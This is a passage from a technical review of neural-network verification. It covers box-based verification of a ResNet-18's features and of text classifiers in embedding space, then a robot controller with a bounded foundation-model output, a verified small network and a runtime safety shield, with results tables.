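Boxes over a wide layer did much worse. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) verified only the last layer of a ResNet-18, over boxes around its 512 penultimate features. One property required that whenever the network predicts "truck", its features indicate wheels more strongly than coloured eyes. Leaving misclassified images out of the boxes reduced the largest violations, and dividing each class into about ten boxes reduced them further. But the only boxes without violations contained a single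 image each, so they are useless for a monitor.

The same conflict appears outside perception. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) verified text classifiers over regions of a language model's sentence embedding space. Smaller regions were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences. Boxes built around rephrasings of a sentence did better on both counts than regions of a fixed shape around it, partly because their size was more suitable and partly because they followed the sentence's meaning more closely.

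### Assumptions that hold by design

A designer can also build the network so that its vectors cannot leave the set. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's controller into two parts. The first, a large model, turns images and instructions into a short list of numbers, and a final function forces each number into the interval from −1 to 1. The second, a small network, chooses the action from this list and readings from safety sensors, such as distances to obstacles.

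The second premise now holds automatically for the large model's output, so it needs no monitor and causes no false alarms. But the proof has to cover the whole box, including lists the large model never produces. Where the proof fails, a runtime shield checks the proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

| Task | Share of input volume proved safe | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield |
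|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Of the two indoor controllers, the one with the larger proved volume needed about nine times as many replacements. The number of interventions depends on which inputs occur and how often the proposed action is unsafe, so volume predicts it as poorly as it predicts a monitor's errors. Even rare interventions can lower performance, since replacing about one action in ninety reduced the pretrained model's success rate by 12 percentage points.

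The proof has a similar weakness. The verifier uses sampling to guarantee, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the volume it certifies is unsafe. If the robot spends its time evenly across 1% of the total volume, the bound on unsafe actions is about 40% for the custom indoor model. The shielded robots had no violations in the simulated tests, so the bound is very pessimistic for those tests.

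On a physical robot, the shield was active in 7.8% of steps. There were no collisions in 18 trials with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it, and the success rate was 61.1% either way. This approach works because distance sensors can measure the danger directly. Corsi and colleagues note that it doesn't cover hazards that a robot has to recognize from images, such as a glass too close to the edge of a table.
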